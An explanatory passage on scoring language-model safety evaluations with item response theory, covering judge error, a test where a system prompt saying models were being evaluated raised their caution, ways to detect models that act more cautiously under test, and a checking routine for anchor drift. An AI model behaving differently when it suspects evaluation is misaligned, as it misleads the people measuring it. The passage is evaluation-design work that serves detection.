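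Stewart and colleagues passed a response only if two language model judges both gave it the top grade. If each judge independently gave that grade to 95% of perfectly safe responses, a perfectly safe model would pass only about 90% of the time. Judging errors may therefore account for some of the 6% to 8% failure rate on the three nearly saturated sets.

### When the model is told to be cautious

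Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested a system prompt telling models that they are being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every HarmBench prompt, it raised θ by a median of 1.69 and by as much as 3.94. A rise of 1.69 would move an average model above about 95% of the others and raise its chance of refusing a typical prompt from 50% to 84%.

Unsurprisingly, models became more cautious when told to. The instruction also combined two messages, so the result doesn't show how much a model changes when it only suspects a test. But the result does show that θ describes a model under particular conditions, including its system prompt. If a model behaves more cautiously in tests than in ordinary use, its θ will overstate its caution in ordinary use, however good the calibration is.

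Anchors can't reveal a change that affects all prompts equally. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first tried a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a model's pattern of responses is given its θ. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it detected at least 80% of runs in which the model was extra cautious on only some prompts, but only 35% of runs in which it was cautious throughout. Comparing θ from a 40-prompt test with the model's earlier θ detected 84% of the runs with caution throughout. This works only if the earlier θ came from normal behaviour.

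### A checking routine for a generated item bank

The order of the checks matters, because a change of judge or a broken prompt can look like drift or a difference between developers.

1. Fix the conditions. Record the judge and its version, the threshold for "safe", the system prompt, the temperature, the response limit, the endpoint and the date. Keep every response so that a new judge can rescore it.
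2. Read the variants, remove those that have lost their harmful intent, and confirm that the rest belong to one class of prompts.
3. Send a sample of prompts to each endpoint several times and score the responses with two judges. This measures ordinary disagreement before anyone looks for change.
4. Choose at least 20 anchors that cover the range of difficulty, and include stored open models that can answer both old and new prompts.
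5. Calibrate the new data, link it to the old scale and plot the anchors' old difficulties against their new ones. O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues, in *How much item drift is too much?*, use a threshold of 0.6 for medical board exams, which usually flags fewer than 15% of anchors. With 80 models in each calibration, chance alone would push about 9% of stable anchors past 0.6, and with 20 models about 40%, so the threshold should depend on the standard errors.
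6. Read the flagged anchors and check their scores with the second judge. Remove those that have really changed, then estimate the link again. Compare it with the link from the stored models, since a gap between the two may mean that most of the anchors have drifted together.
7. Compare developers at the same θ, separately for each class of prompts. With few models, test whole families or perturbations, because single prompts provide too little data.
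8. Count how many anchors the newest models still fail. If they fail almost none, add harder prompts and calibrate them on models from several years.
9. Include the error of the link in each model's margin of error. For near ties, score the models again on different halves of the prompts, and report a tie if the order keeps changing.
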